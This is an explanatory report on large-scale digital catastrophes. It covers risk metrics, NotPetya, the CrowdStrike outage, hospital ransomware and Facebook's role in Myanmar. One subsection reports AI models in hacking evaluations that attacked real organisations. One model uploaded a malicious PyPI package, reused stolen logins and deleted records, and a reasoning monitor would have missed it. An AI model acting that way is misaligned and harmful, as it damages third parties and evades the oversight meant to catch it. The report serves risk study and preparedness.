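# Preparing for large-scale catastrophes caused by digital technology

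## What a societal-scale digital catastrophe is and how risk is assessed

Digital technology now runs much of what a modern society depends on, from payments and power grids to the news people read. A fault or an attack in one widely shared system can hurt a great many people within hours. Platforms, surveillance tools and artificial intelligence can also do damage too slowly to notice from week to week, such as by weakening a free press or public trust in elections. The questions for risk assessment are whether digital harm can match the harm done by weapons, and how anyone would know in time to prepare.

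Much of the difficulty is deciding what to count. There is no common unit for comparing a failure that freezes a country's payments for a week with a missile that kills two hundred people. Ranking one above the other involves a judgment, perhaps an unnoticed one, about how to weigh money against lives.

### Societal-scale harm and global catastrophe

Societal-scale harm is harm that falls on a whole society or its institutions, or on very many people at once. One origin of the term is *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of AI risks by two computer scientists at Berkeley. *TASRA* distinguishes harm to individuals from harm to an entire society, but it also counts harm to individuals and groups as societal-scale once it is "sufficiently widespread", a threshold it does not quantify. It sorts harms by who is accountable, with types ranging from damage for which nobody in particular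 is responsible to AI that states use as a weapon. Digital harms and weapons are therefore overlapping categories.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. This is a higher threshold, and there is no agreement on exactly where it lies. According to the website for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, an event that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion is too small to qualify, while one that kills 10 million or costs $10 trillion qualifies even if some region escapes. The editors saw no need yet to set an exact cut-off between these figures. Baum (2009), in *Review of Global Catastrophic Risks*, nonetheless read the higher figures as the definition.

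Other definitions depend on how many people are affected. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects about 10% of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, over a wide area, but humanity could eventually recover. They call a risk existential if humanity could never recover. The people affected need not die, and their examples of catastrophic risk include AI-enabled surveillance of hundreds of millions of people. A cyber attack that cost $12 trillion and killed nobody would be catastrophic by Bostrom and Ćirković's definition, but whether it met Grey and Segerie's would depend on how many people it affected. Legislators who need a firm cutoff usually set it in deaths or dollars. The level at which a law or policy begins to treat a risk as catastrophic is its catastrophe threshold.

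### Likelihood, impact and expected loss

Much of the formal vocabulary of risk assessment comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981). *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer takes the form (*s*, *p*, *x*), where *s* is a scenario, *p* its probability, or likelihood, and *x* the resulting damage, or impact. The US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) kept these questions and added a time horizon. The same scheme can therefore be used for both missile attacks and software failures.

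An analyst calculates expected loss by multiplying *p* by *x* for each scenario and adding up the results. For example, if a sudden outage had a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion loss over the next five years, the expected loss would be 0.02 × $100 billion, or $2 billion. This figure helps show whether a safeguard is worth its cost. A safeguard that halved the chance of the outage would reduce the expected loss by $1 billion, so on money alone it would be worth buying for $300 million but not for $3 billion.

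Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyber attack on a major payments system at three levels of severity (Lloyd's, 2023). The middle loss in the table below is an estimate derived from the published total.

| Severity | Chance | Global loss over five years | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion | $73 billion |
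| Severe | 0.50% | about $9 trillion | about $45 billion |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion | $19 billion |

The last column sums to about $137 billion, which Lloyd's reports as $140 billion. The mildest version accounts for more than half of this total. The $16 trillion attack, the only one of the three clearly above $10 trillion, contributes about a seventh.

Lloyd's gives the attack a 3.32% chance of happening over five years, but also calls it a one-in-30-year event. These figures are inconsistent, because an event that happens once every 30 years on average has about a 15% chance of happening in any five-year period. If the percentages are annual, the expected loss over five years is above $600 billion.

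Even a correct expected loss doesn't show how large the loss could be. A 2% chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected value as a certain loss of $2 billion, but a finance ministry could absorb the smaller loss and might not cope with the larger one. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick thought "probability times consequence" misleading and preferred "probability and consequence". They wanted risk described by a curve that shows the chance of exceeding each size of loss. In the Lloyd's case, the curve shows roughly a 3.9% chance of losing at least $2.2 trillion, a 0.6% chance of losing about $9 trillion or more, and a 0.12% chance of losing $16 trillion.

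Records of small incidents are plentiful, but they are less informative about the probability of severe ones. Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026) reports that Australian authorities responded to 1,524 cyber incidents in 2025–26, none of which led to a denial of essential systems. Even if the incidents were independent draws from the same distribution, which they surely aren't, zero in 1,524 would still be statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 500, or three such denials a year at 1,500 incidents a year.

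Kaplan and Garrick distinguished frequency from probability, which people often confuse. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, while a probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief. When there are no trials to draw on, analysts have only probabilities, which they usually obtain through expert elicitation, the structured collection of probability judgements from specialists. Because these judgements express informed belief, two careful panels can disagree without either having made a mistake.

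Governments that have to rank dozens of risks at once mostly use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against impact, rather than curves. The matrix in the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) has five likelihood bands, from under 0.2% to over 25%, and five impact levels, from minor to catastrophic. The invented outage, at 2%, would fall in the middle band with everything else between 1% and 5%, and critics object that a grid this coarse puts very different risks in the same box. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) contrasts numerical analysis with qualitative assessment, which yields adjectives such as "small". A matrix has elements of both, since it sorts numerical estimates into labelled categories.

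Officials place each risk on this grid using its reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version excluding highly unlikely extremes, rather than its most likely version. This keeps plans in proportion, but it may also keep the most extreme scenarios off the grid, and a global catastrophe would probably be one of them.

### Four measures for comparing a digital harm with a weapon

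Kaplan and Garrick allowed damage, *x*, to be a list covering several kinds of harm, such as lives and property. Four entries are enough to compare a digital harm with a weapon: deaths and injuries, financial loss, the number of people affected, and reversibility. The opposite of reversibility is irremediability, the degree to which nobody can undo a harm or restore its victims to their earlier position.

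A harm can rank high on one measure, such as money lost, but low on another, such as how permanent it is. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. That sum is comparable to the cost of a war, but Critch and Russell point out that people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. They add that this might not always be possible with more powerful systems.

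The May 2023 attack on the file-transfer service MOVEit had nearly the opposite profile. It exposed the personal data of some 64 million people and hit more than 2,000 organisations, Computer Weekly reported. But the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that grades cyber events, used MOVEit in a trial of its method on three attacks to show that the most talked-about attacks are not necessarily the ones that cost the UK economy most. The attack's reach was very wide, and its irremediability is probably also high, since nobody can take back personal data once it has been exposed.

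The centre scores and compares incidents on a severity scale with five ranked categories. According to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025), the category depends on how many organisations lost at least £1,000 in their UK operations and how much they lost in total. Category 5 covers incidents with total losses above £5 billion and more than 136,000 organisations affected. The 2025 attack that shut down Jaguar Land Rover's assembly lines cost £1.9 billion and was rated Category 3, according to Computer Weekly. The scale does not count deaths, so an attack that killed hospital patients but caused little financial loss would score low.

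A second British scale, set out in the National Cyber Security Centre's *Categorising UK cyber incidents*, does take deaths into account. It reserves its top level for attacks that disrupt essential services for a sustained period or affect national security, and that lead to severe economic or social consequences or to loss of life. Its numbering also runs the other way, with Category 1 as the worst. The same attack can therefore receive different grades simply because one scale includes loss of life and the other is based on financial loss.

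In Lloyd's *Geopolitical conflict scenario*, the modelled war costs the world $14.5 trillion over five years on average, about four times the average for the payments attack. But the ranges overlap. The war costs between $7.8 trillion and $50 trillion, so the worst cyber case, at $16 trillion, costs about twice as much as the mildest war. Both models measure lost gross domestic product, which does not count deaths directly, and deaths are a large part of why people fear war more than a payments failure.

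The gap in deaths between digital attacks and bombs is much harder to close. A bomb kills directly, but a digital attack mostly has to disrupt something else that people need to stay alive, so its death toll depends on cascading failure, in which a failure spreads from one system to others that depend on it. The UK Government rates a national power outage as unlikely but catastrophic because it could set off a rapid "domino effect" across water, communications and transport. It also says a hostile state might try large-scale cyber attacks on power grids. How many people such an attack killed would depend on how far the failure spread, how long it lasted, and whether hospitals had working generators.

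### Sudden harm, slow harm and preparation

All of these calculations require a discrete event. An acute risk is the risk of such an event, like a fire or a grid failure, that happens at an identifiable time and calls for an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that wears down security, the economy or a way of life over years.

Disaster planners already recognise disasters that develop slowly. *Disaster Risk Reduction Terminology*, from Dominica's Office of Disaster Management, includes slow-onset disasters and gives drought and sea-level rise as examples. But a drought causes losses that can be measured, such as failed crops. The definition of disaster in the Southern African Development Community's *Key concepts* covers human, material, economic and environmental losses, but has no category for the loss of a right or of an independent court.

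Much of the feared damage from AI is gradual. In *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 papers and sorted the large-scale risks into 13 categories, including the erosion of democracy and of fundamental rights. They concluded that such risks tend to build up and seldom arrive as sudden events. They recorded the risks academics describe and did not judge how plausible they were.

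Suppose a country slowly loses its press freedom as platforms take the advertising money, officials put reporters under surveillance, and editors grow careful. The outage's risk could be calculated in one line, but this loss can't be expressed as (*s*, *p*, *x*). The scenario has no clear boundaries because no single event or date marks it, so there is nothing to assign a probability to, and the damage has no agreed unit. Missing data are not the main obstacle, since degrees of belief can stand in for data. An analyst could define an event, such as "the country drops below a certain score on a press-freedom index by 2030", and ask experts for its probability. But that still would not show how much harm the drop does, or how to compare that harm with a loss of $100 billion.

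The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* acknowledges this, describing the usual probabilistic assessments as "less effective" for such risks. It also notes that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious. A country with few reporters left to check rumours, for example, might well fare worse in a long outage than one with many. The estimated impact of an outage would then include part of the harm from losing reporters, even though that loss is not itself quantified.

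A glossary from the Asian Disaster Reduction Center (ADRC) distinguishes prevention, which avoids harm, from mitigation and preparedness, which limit it. Preparedness means the plans, people, stocks and legal powers that a society puts in place before an emergency to reduce the damage. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), links preparedness to early warning and to an orderly transition from response to recovery, which means restoring what the emergency damaged.

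In the outage example, prevention lowers the 2% and preparedness lowers the $100 billion. Halving either one reduces the expected loss by $1 billion. Preparedness has the practical advantage that it can work without a good estimate of the probability or even a known cause. A backup generator runs whether the grid failed through sabotage or a software fault. But such emergency plans start only when something triggers them. When press freedom declines, nobody can name the day on which the plan should begin, and a government that waits for an unmistakable sign may be too late to do anything but attempt recovery.

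## NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage: sudden failures measured against weapons

Sabotage and software faults can cause similar damage. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released the malicious software known as NotPetya, and in July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. Both arrived through software that the victims had good reason to trust, and both stopped large organisations in many countries within hours.

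### NotPetya

The attack began with M.E.Doc, a program that about 80% of Ukrainian businesses used to pay their taxes. According to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021), the attackers reportedly stole a password from an employee of the small firm that made the program. They exploited a server that nobody had updated in four years, hid back doors in the program's updates, and used these to send out the malware.

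From there it spread without human help, using two tools. The first, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows to run code on other machines. The US National Security Agency had built it, and hackers had leaked it that April. Microsoft had already released a patch, but many firms put off updates for fear of breaking their own software. The second tool, Mimikatz, pulled passwords from a computer's memory. If NotPetya got into one unpatched computer, it could collect an administrator's password there and log in to the patched machines around it. A message on the screen demanded a ransom, but paying was useless because the attackers had kept no record of the decryption codes.

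The Danish shipping company Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's sea freight capacity, had M.E.Doc installed on a computer in Odessa. Its IT staff had warned that systems were out of date and that parts of the network were not separated enough from one another. They had budgeted for a redesign, but it stalled because it did not count towards the IT executives' pay. NotPetya paralysed 17 of the company's 76 ports. Staff took about two hours to disconnect the global network, and employees later took bookings on paper, over WhatsApp and through Gmail.

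Maersk had backups for most of its servers but not for its domain controllers, the roughly 150 machines that determined who could use which system. Each could be restored from the others, but the malware wiped all of them at once except one in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the office offline. Two employees carried its data to Britain in a relay through Nigeria. Maersk then rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, though full recovery took nearly two months. These times depended heavily on luck, and nobody knows how long recovery would have taken without the power cut.

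The White House put NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion. In *Pirates without Borders*, the Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) identified eight listed companies that the malware hit directly, whose reported costs add up to about $1.8 billion. They then used supply-chain records to trace those companies' customers, which had not been hit directly. They conservatively estimated that these customers lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times as much.

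The failure cascaded, but only a short way. Losses were concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers, and Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. The affected firms spent their cash reserves, drew on bank credit and kept up both investment and employment. But the study excluded Ukrainian firms, government agencies and hospitals, so it measured the damage to bystanders much better than the damage to Ukraine, the target.

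Britain and the United States formally blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Russia denied responsibility and pointed out that the malware had infected Russian computers too. Two of the victims were the state-controlled energy companies Rosneft and Gazprom. These infections are quite good evidence that whoever released NotPetya could not control where it went, though they are only weak evidence of Russia's innocence.

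### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside a computer's operating system and monitors it for attacks. In 2024 the company released new versions of the software in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It released small data files describing new attack techniques without this staging, because they were meant to allow a quick response.

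According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new detection data for Windows machines at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July. Part of the data was faulty, but a bug in the program that checked it let it through. When Falcon loaded the data, it tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file 78 minutes after releasing it, at 05:27. This protected computers that had not yet received the file, but many that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download a correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

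Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had hit 8.5 million devices, under 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were far out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers included many companies that run critical services. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

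The most widely quoted estimate of the CrowdStrike outage's cost, from the insurance firm Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), is $5.4 billion in direct losses to the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage disrupted about a quarter of them, including every airline on the list. Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion. Parametrix modeled these figures rather than adding up reported losses. Fortune (2024) reported that Delta Air Lines put its own cost at $500 million, more than three times Parametrix's average for an airline.

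The estimate also omits smaller companies, most of the world outside the United States, and knock-on losses. If the knock-on losses had been four times the direct ones, as they were after NotPetya, the total for the companies it covers and their customers would have been about $27 billion. The ratio was probably lower, since most machines were working again sooner, but nobody seems to have measured it.

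### Why an attack and an error looked alike

Both failures arrived through software updates, a channel that organisations leave open on purpose. An update comes automatically from a trusted supplier, often with permission to change almost anything on the machine. When thousands of organisations run the same program, one bad update can stop them all at once, so they compete for the same technicians and can't easily cover for one another. Parametrix concluded that the CrowdStrike product, which companies had bought for protection, had also tied them to a common point of failure.

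Some of the same safeguards would have helped in both cases. The CrowdStrike file did not affect Mac or Linux machines, so companies with a mix of systems kept part of their operations running. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million to NotPetya, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems. Stronger barriers inside Maersk's network could have confined the malware to the company's Ukrainian office. If CrowdStrike had released its faulty file in stages, the damage could have been limited to a small group of test machines. CrowdStrike promised staged releases after the outage, although distributing defences more slowly gives attackers more time.

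Intent mattered more once the damage had begun. NotPetya's developers designed it to spread and destroy data, while CrowdStrike's file did neither. CrowdStrike also worked to end the outage it had caused, with help from hundreds of Microsoft engineers. Victims of an attack can't count on that kind of help, and they also have to consider whether the attacker is still inside the network.

### Deaths in hospitals

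None of these estimates counts deaths. The best evidence that digital attacks kill comes from ransomware in hospitals, where criminals lock the computer systems and demand payment to restore them. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

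Hospitals with poor computer security might also provide poor care, so simply comparing attacked hospitals with others could be misleading. Neprash and colleagues therefore compared each attacked hospital with hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later, which were also vulnerable but not yet under attack. For deaths, they looked at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began. Later arrivals are a different mix of patients, because ambulances take some of the sickest people elsewhere during an attack.

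Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reports that hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. It also reports a 34–38% rise in hospital deaths among patients already admitted. SecureWorld (2024) reported that about three in every hundred Medicare inpatients normally die, compared with about four during an attack. While an attack lasts, staff may not know what drugs a patient takes or is allergic to, someone has to carry laboratory results by hand, and nurses can't monitor patients remotely.

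One extra death per hundred patients is a large effect for a computer fault. Still, Neprash stressed to New Hampshire Public Radio (2023) that dying in hospital remains very unlikely, even during an attack. The attacks are also rare enough to keep the total low, and the researchers estimated that they caused between 42 and 67 deaths among Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

That almost certainly undercounts all deaths, since it excludes younger patients and people who died after an ambulance took them elsewhere. The 2026 review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* describes a study by Pham and colleagues of hospitals near one that was under attack. Among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital, the share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. The study may have included very few of these patients, as 4.5% could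 mean one survivor in 22. But the finding suggests that an attack on one hospital can kill patients in nearby hospitals whose computers still work.

### Modelling a loss that nobody has seen

The analytics firm CyberCube expected the CrowdStrike outage to cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, potentially the largest single loss in the 20-year history of cyber insurance, CIO Dive reported. But CyberCube also thought the loss was far smaller than those for which leading insurers hold capital. Losses that large exist only in models, and the Lloyd's scenario of an attack on a major payments system is one of the few such models that outsiders can examine.

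The modelled loss begins with the organisations under attack, which stop working normally and have to pay for repairs. It then spreads to industries that depend on the payments network, and to productivity and consumer confidence. Lloyd's divides the five-year loss of global GDP among countries based on factors such as their use of e-commerce and the size of their financial sectors. The United States' share is $1.1 trillion, China's is $470 billion and Japan's is $200 billion. The shock is severe in the first year, and Lloyd's assumes a full recovery by the third.

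The headline figure of $3.5 trillion is the average loss across the three levels of severity, weighted by their probabilities. The other published numbers are roughly consistent with this, since the expected loss of $140 billion divided by the 3.94% chance that any of the three attacks happens is about $3.55 trillion. The headline figure is therefore the average loss if an attack happens, and it doesn't reflect how likely an attack is.

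Even the mildest version, at $2.2 trillion, would cost 220 times as much as NotPetya. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion, less than NotPetya, so it does not fall between the two. Lloyd's *Counting the economic cost* acknowledges that there are few precedents and that its figures will change as evidence builds up. Its probabilities are therefore degrees of belief, in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, and "1 in 200 years" is not based on two centuries of records.

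Lloyd's also argues that such an attack would be difficult. Most payments companies run their own in-house software and have few components in common, so only an extremely sophisticated attack could bring down the whole system. The CrowdStrike outage, nine months after Lloyd's published the scenario, weakened this argument. Banks with quite different payment systems shared a security product, and a single file disrupted many of them on the same morning. A list of payment software would therefore miss some of the common dependencies, though this doesn't make a $2.2 trillion loss likely.

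An attacker might not need to hit the whole system. Economists at the New York Fed modelled the network that American banks use to make large payments to one another. They found that disabling any one of the five most active banks would affect 38% of the network on average, according to MBA NewsLink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System ‘Pre-Mortem’ Cyber Risk*.

AI could change at least three quantities in such a model, namely the number of people able to attempt an attack, the share of attempts that succeed, and the damage each success does. These multiply, so doubling all three would raise the expected loss eightfold. This calculation applies to attacks that a person decides to make, but in 2026 several AI companies and testers found cases of attacks that no person had decided to make.

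### AI systems that attacked real targets during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The models had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nine days before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had reported that several of its own models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which a Claude model that had deliberately been given internet access took unauthorised actions online.

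In September Anthropic published a longer assessment, which added a fourth incident. The incident that worried the company most involved its model Claude Mythos 5, which registered an account on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. This was NotPetya's method on a tiny scale, since the victims installed software from a source that nearly everybody trusts.

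Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had been reckless. Researchers changed the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and reran it from points in the original transcript. Stronger signs that the systems were real made little difference to its actions, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

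The tests give two very different rates for judging how likely this is to happen again. The first three incidents comprised six runs, out of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. In a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted target, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The second rate applies only once several things have gone wrong. Estimating the risk would mean multiplying it by the chance of those conditions arising, which depends on how carefully people set up the tests and how many they run.

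The actual harm was small by every measure used for NotPetya, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no coordination between models. It had removed the safeguards its public products have, as is normal in such tests, and it considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic is assessing its own products, though it has also given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. Whatever METR finds, it is troubling that a monitoring system that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the reasoning that the targets were simulated.

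These cases are hard to classify as either attack or error. People misconfigured a network setting, and the software then carried out a deliberate sequence of hostile steps against targets nobody had intended to attack.

### Are these weapons of mass destruction?

The US Department of Defense limits "weapons of mass destruction" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons that can cause great destruction or mass casualties, so malware falls outside the definition however much harm it does. In *Digital Weapons of Mass Destabilization*, a report from Arizona State University's Threatcasting Lab, Johnson, Brown and Massad argue that a weapon's effects should matter more than its type. They propose a new category for digital weapons whose main result is massive social, political and economic upheaval, even if nobody dies in the initial attack.

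They cite NotPetya as a precedent. It shut down six power companies, two airports, more than 22 banks and nearly every national government agency in Ukraine. They argue that planners have concentrated on damage to infrastructure and paid little attention to the social disorder that follows. That criticism has some merit. An agency that prepares only for explosions and poison may have no plan for a week in which a country's banks and ministries stop working, and a broader definition would at least make someone responsible for the problem.

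The evidence that digital weapons can match traditional weapons is much weaker. It comes from a two-day workshop in February 2020, where participants imagined about 45 futures. In one, hackers corrupt the sensors on fully automated farms, and nobody notices until crops fail around the world. Scenarios like this can reveal a vulnerability that planners had overlooked, but they can't show that the event is likely, or even that it would unfold as described.

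*WMD in the Digital Age* (Bajema, 2018), a paper from the US National Defense University, focuses on traditional weapons of mass destruction. It treats digital technology as important mainly because it could make these weapons easier to build, for example through 3D-printed parts or online databases of genetic sequences. Bajema acknowledged that the new technologies had few direct links to such weapons at the time.

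The obvious objection to Johnson and colleagues is that digital attacks rarely kill and that victims can usually undo the damage. Their report includes the 2013 sarin attack in Syria as a comparison.

| Event | Deaths | Financial loss | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | No count | $10 billion | Much of Ukraine's economy and government; multinationals | Maersk recovered in about two months |
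| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | No count | $5.4 billion for large US companies | 8.5 million devices | About 99% of machines back in ten days |
| Ransomware in US hospitals, 2016–2021 | 42–67 Medicare patients | No total | Patients in attacked and nearby hospitals | Hospital volume back in three weeks; deaths permanent |
| Sarin attack in Syria, 2013 | 1,500 | No estimate | Civilians in the area attacked | Deaths permanent |

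The reply is convincing on deaths. The sarin attack killed more than 20 times as many people as the highest estimate for six years of hospital ransomware, so it would still have killed more even if that estimate were ten times too low. NotPetya's $10 billion cost was enormous for a piece of software, but Bostrom and Ćirković gave that same figure as too small for a global catastrophe. "Mass destruction" describes neither event well. "Mass destabilization" fits what happened in Ukraine better, but the term requires no deaths and no minimum loss, so it could cover almost any serious cyber attack.

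The damage was only partly reversible. Customers of the companies that NotPetya hit were more likely to switch suppliers, and some hospital patients died. The recoveries also depended on other systems that still worked. Maersk's employees could use Gmail, WhatsApp and passenger flights, its rivals could carry some of the cargo, and its customers could borrow from their banks. Hospitals under attack could send ambulances to neighbouring hospitals. An attack that disabled power, communications and payments together would remove most of these substitutes, so the ten-day recoveries and low death tolls are weak evidence of how a country would cope with one.

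## Facebook in Myanmar: a platform's part in mass violence

NotPetya and the CrowdStrike update did their damage by stopping computers. In Myanmar, Facebook kept working throughout the violence, and soldiers did most of the killing. To judge the platform's part, we would need to know how much of the violence would have happened without it, and nobody has measured that.

### From the first smartphones to August 2017

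The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from western Myanmar's northern Rakhine State. Successive governments denied most of them citizenship, restricted their travel and marriages, and expelled many of them in the 1970s and 1990s, before Facebook existed. In 2012 two waves of violence in the state killed 192 people by the government's count and displaced more than 140,000, mostly Rohingya. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar* (2018), a local political party, monks' organisations and officials had helped create the conditions for the violence through months of hostile publications, rallies and boycotts of Muslim shops.

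In 2009 less than 1% of people in Myanmar had a smartphone or home internet, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2018), a study that Facebook commissioned from the non-profit consultancy. Access grew very fast once the government opened the telecoms market. By January 2018 about 20 million of the country's 53 million people used Facebook, roughly as many as used the internet at all. Most phones came with the app installed, and some shops set up accounts for customers who never learned their own passwords.

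Hatred of the Rohingya spread on Facebook as the platform grew. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) cites a 2013 post, still online five years later, that called for fighting Muslims "the way Hitler did the Jews". In July 2014 a post falsely accusing two Muslim men of rape triggered deadly riots in Mandalay, and the authorities blocked Facebook on the third day.

On 25 August 2017 the Rohingya armed group ARSA attacked a military base and up to 30 security outposts, killing 12 people. Within hours the army began what it called "clearance operations" against the whole Rohingya population. Soldiers shot villagers as they fled, raped women and girls, and burned houses with people inside. The UN mission considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. It reported that nearly 725,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh by mid-August 2018, and that at least 392 villages,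 40% of all settlements in northern Rakhine, had been burned down or otherwise destroyed.

The mission found that "the role of social media is significant" and that Facebook, which was the internet for most users in Myanmar, was "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate". It described the company's response as "slow and ineffective" and called for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. In its longer detailed findings, which Amnesty quotes, the mission described the link between hate speech and real-world violence as "more than circumstantial". Its chair, Marzuki Darusman, had used stronger words that March, telling reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018).

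### How Facebook may have added to the violence

The best-documented mechanism is the military's covert use of the platform. Amnesty cites a New York Times investigation which found that hundreds of military personnel ran fake accounts and pages about news and celebrities, and flooded them with inflammatory posts at peak viewing times. Facebook confirmed part of this in August 2018, when it removed 52 pages and 18 accounts and said that some apparently independent pages had been used to push the military's messages. It also banned 20 people and organisations, including the commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, who had posted openly. During the operations he wrote that the "Bengali problem" was an "unfinished job", and the UN mission used that post as evidence of genocidal intent.

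The shortage of moderators is also well documented, though the reported numbers conflict. Facebook staff admitted in mid-2014 that a single Burmese-speaking moderator, based in Dublin, was covering Myanmar. In June 2018 the company told US legislators that it had added "dozens" over the previous two years. But a book by the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang put the total in April 2018 at five, or one for every 3.6 million users.

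Reporting a post seldom helped. In June 2017 a Facebook representative told the digital rights researcher Victoire Rio that the company reviewed reports within six hours on average. Rio's organisation tested this and found that Facebook took more than 48 hours to review most reports, if anyone reviewed them at all. UN investigators reported one post four times after commenters on it called for the killing of a human rights defender. Each time, Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules.

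Amnesty places the most emphasis on a third mechanism, ranking. Facebook's software selects the posts each user sees and prioritises those likely to get reactions, comments and shares, because engaged users see more advertisements. This tends to promote angry posts. In 2016 Facebook researchers studying extremism in German political groups reported that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of the times people joined extremist groups.

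The evidence on ranking in Myanmar itself is thinner and comes largely from activists. One of them had promoted peace stickers that Facebook released for users to place on hateful posts. The activist said that the software counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people. Rio described a surge of clickbait websites after ARSA's first attacks in 2016, many of which carried false stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques. Facebook paid publishers according to engagement, and a successful site could earn ten times the average salary, so Rio thought some of the owners only wanted the money.

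This evidence shows that hateful posts were common and that Facebook did little to stop them. To cause violence, the posts would also have had to change what people believed or thought permissible, and then what they did. Researchers have mostly inferred these later steps. For example, one researcher analysed 15,000 posts from a group of Buddhist nationalist supporters and found that interactions jumped by 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017. But ARSA attacked on the 25th, and the attack could have caused both the anger online and the army's response.

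The army would probably have acted without Facebook. It had carried out a smaller version of the same operation in 2016, and it began airlifting soldiers into Rakhine in early August 2017, before the ARSA attack. Its troops were under a single command and did not need Facebook to coordinate them. The platform is more likely to have influenced the Rakhine civilians who joined in, mostly by looting and burning, and the wider public, which strongly supported the operations. But Facebook was not the only source of anti-Rohingya propaganda. In November 2016 a state newspaper had compared the Rohingya to "human fleas".

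### Linked to the harm, or a contributor to it?

Under the UN's principles on business and human rights, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should help to repair it. A company that is only linked to the harm through its products has a weaker duty, mainly to use what influence it has. BSR and Amnesty applied these principles to Facebook and reached different conclusions.

BSR consulted about 60 people and visited Myanmar twice. It concluded that Facebook was "directly linked" to the incitement, but that the users who broke the rules, not Facebook, had caused or contributed to it. It added that the relationship between posts and offline harm was "not fully understood". Facebook paid for the study, though BSR kept editorial control. The study concentrated on future risks instead of past conduct. News outlets treated the result as an admission of guilt. Opinio Juris' *Human rights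 impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) disputed that reading and called the assessment "anodyne".

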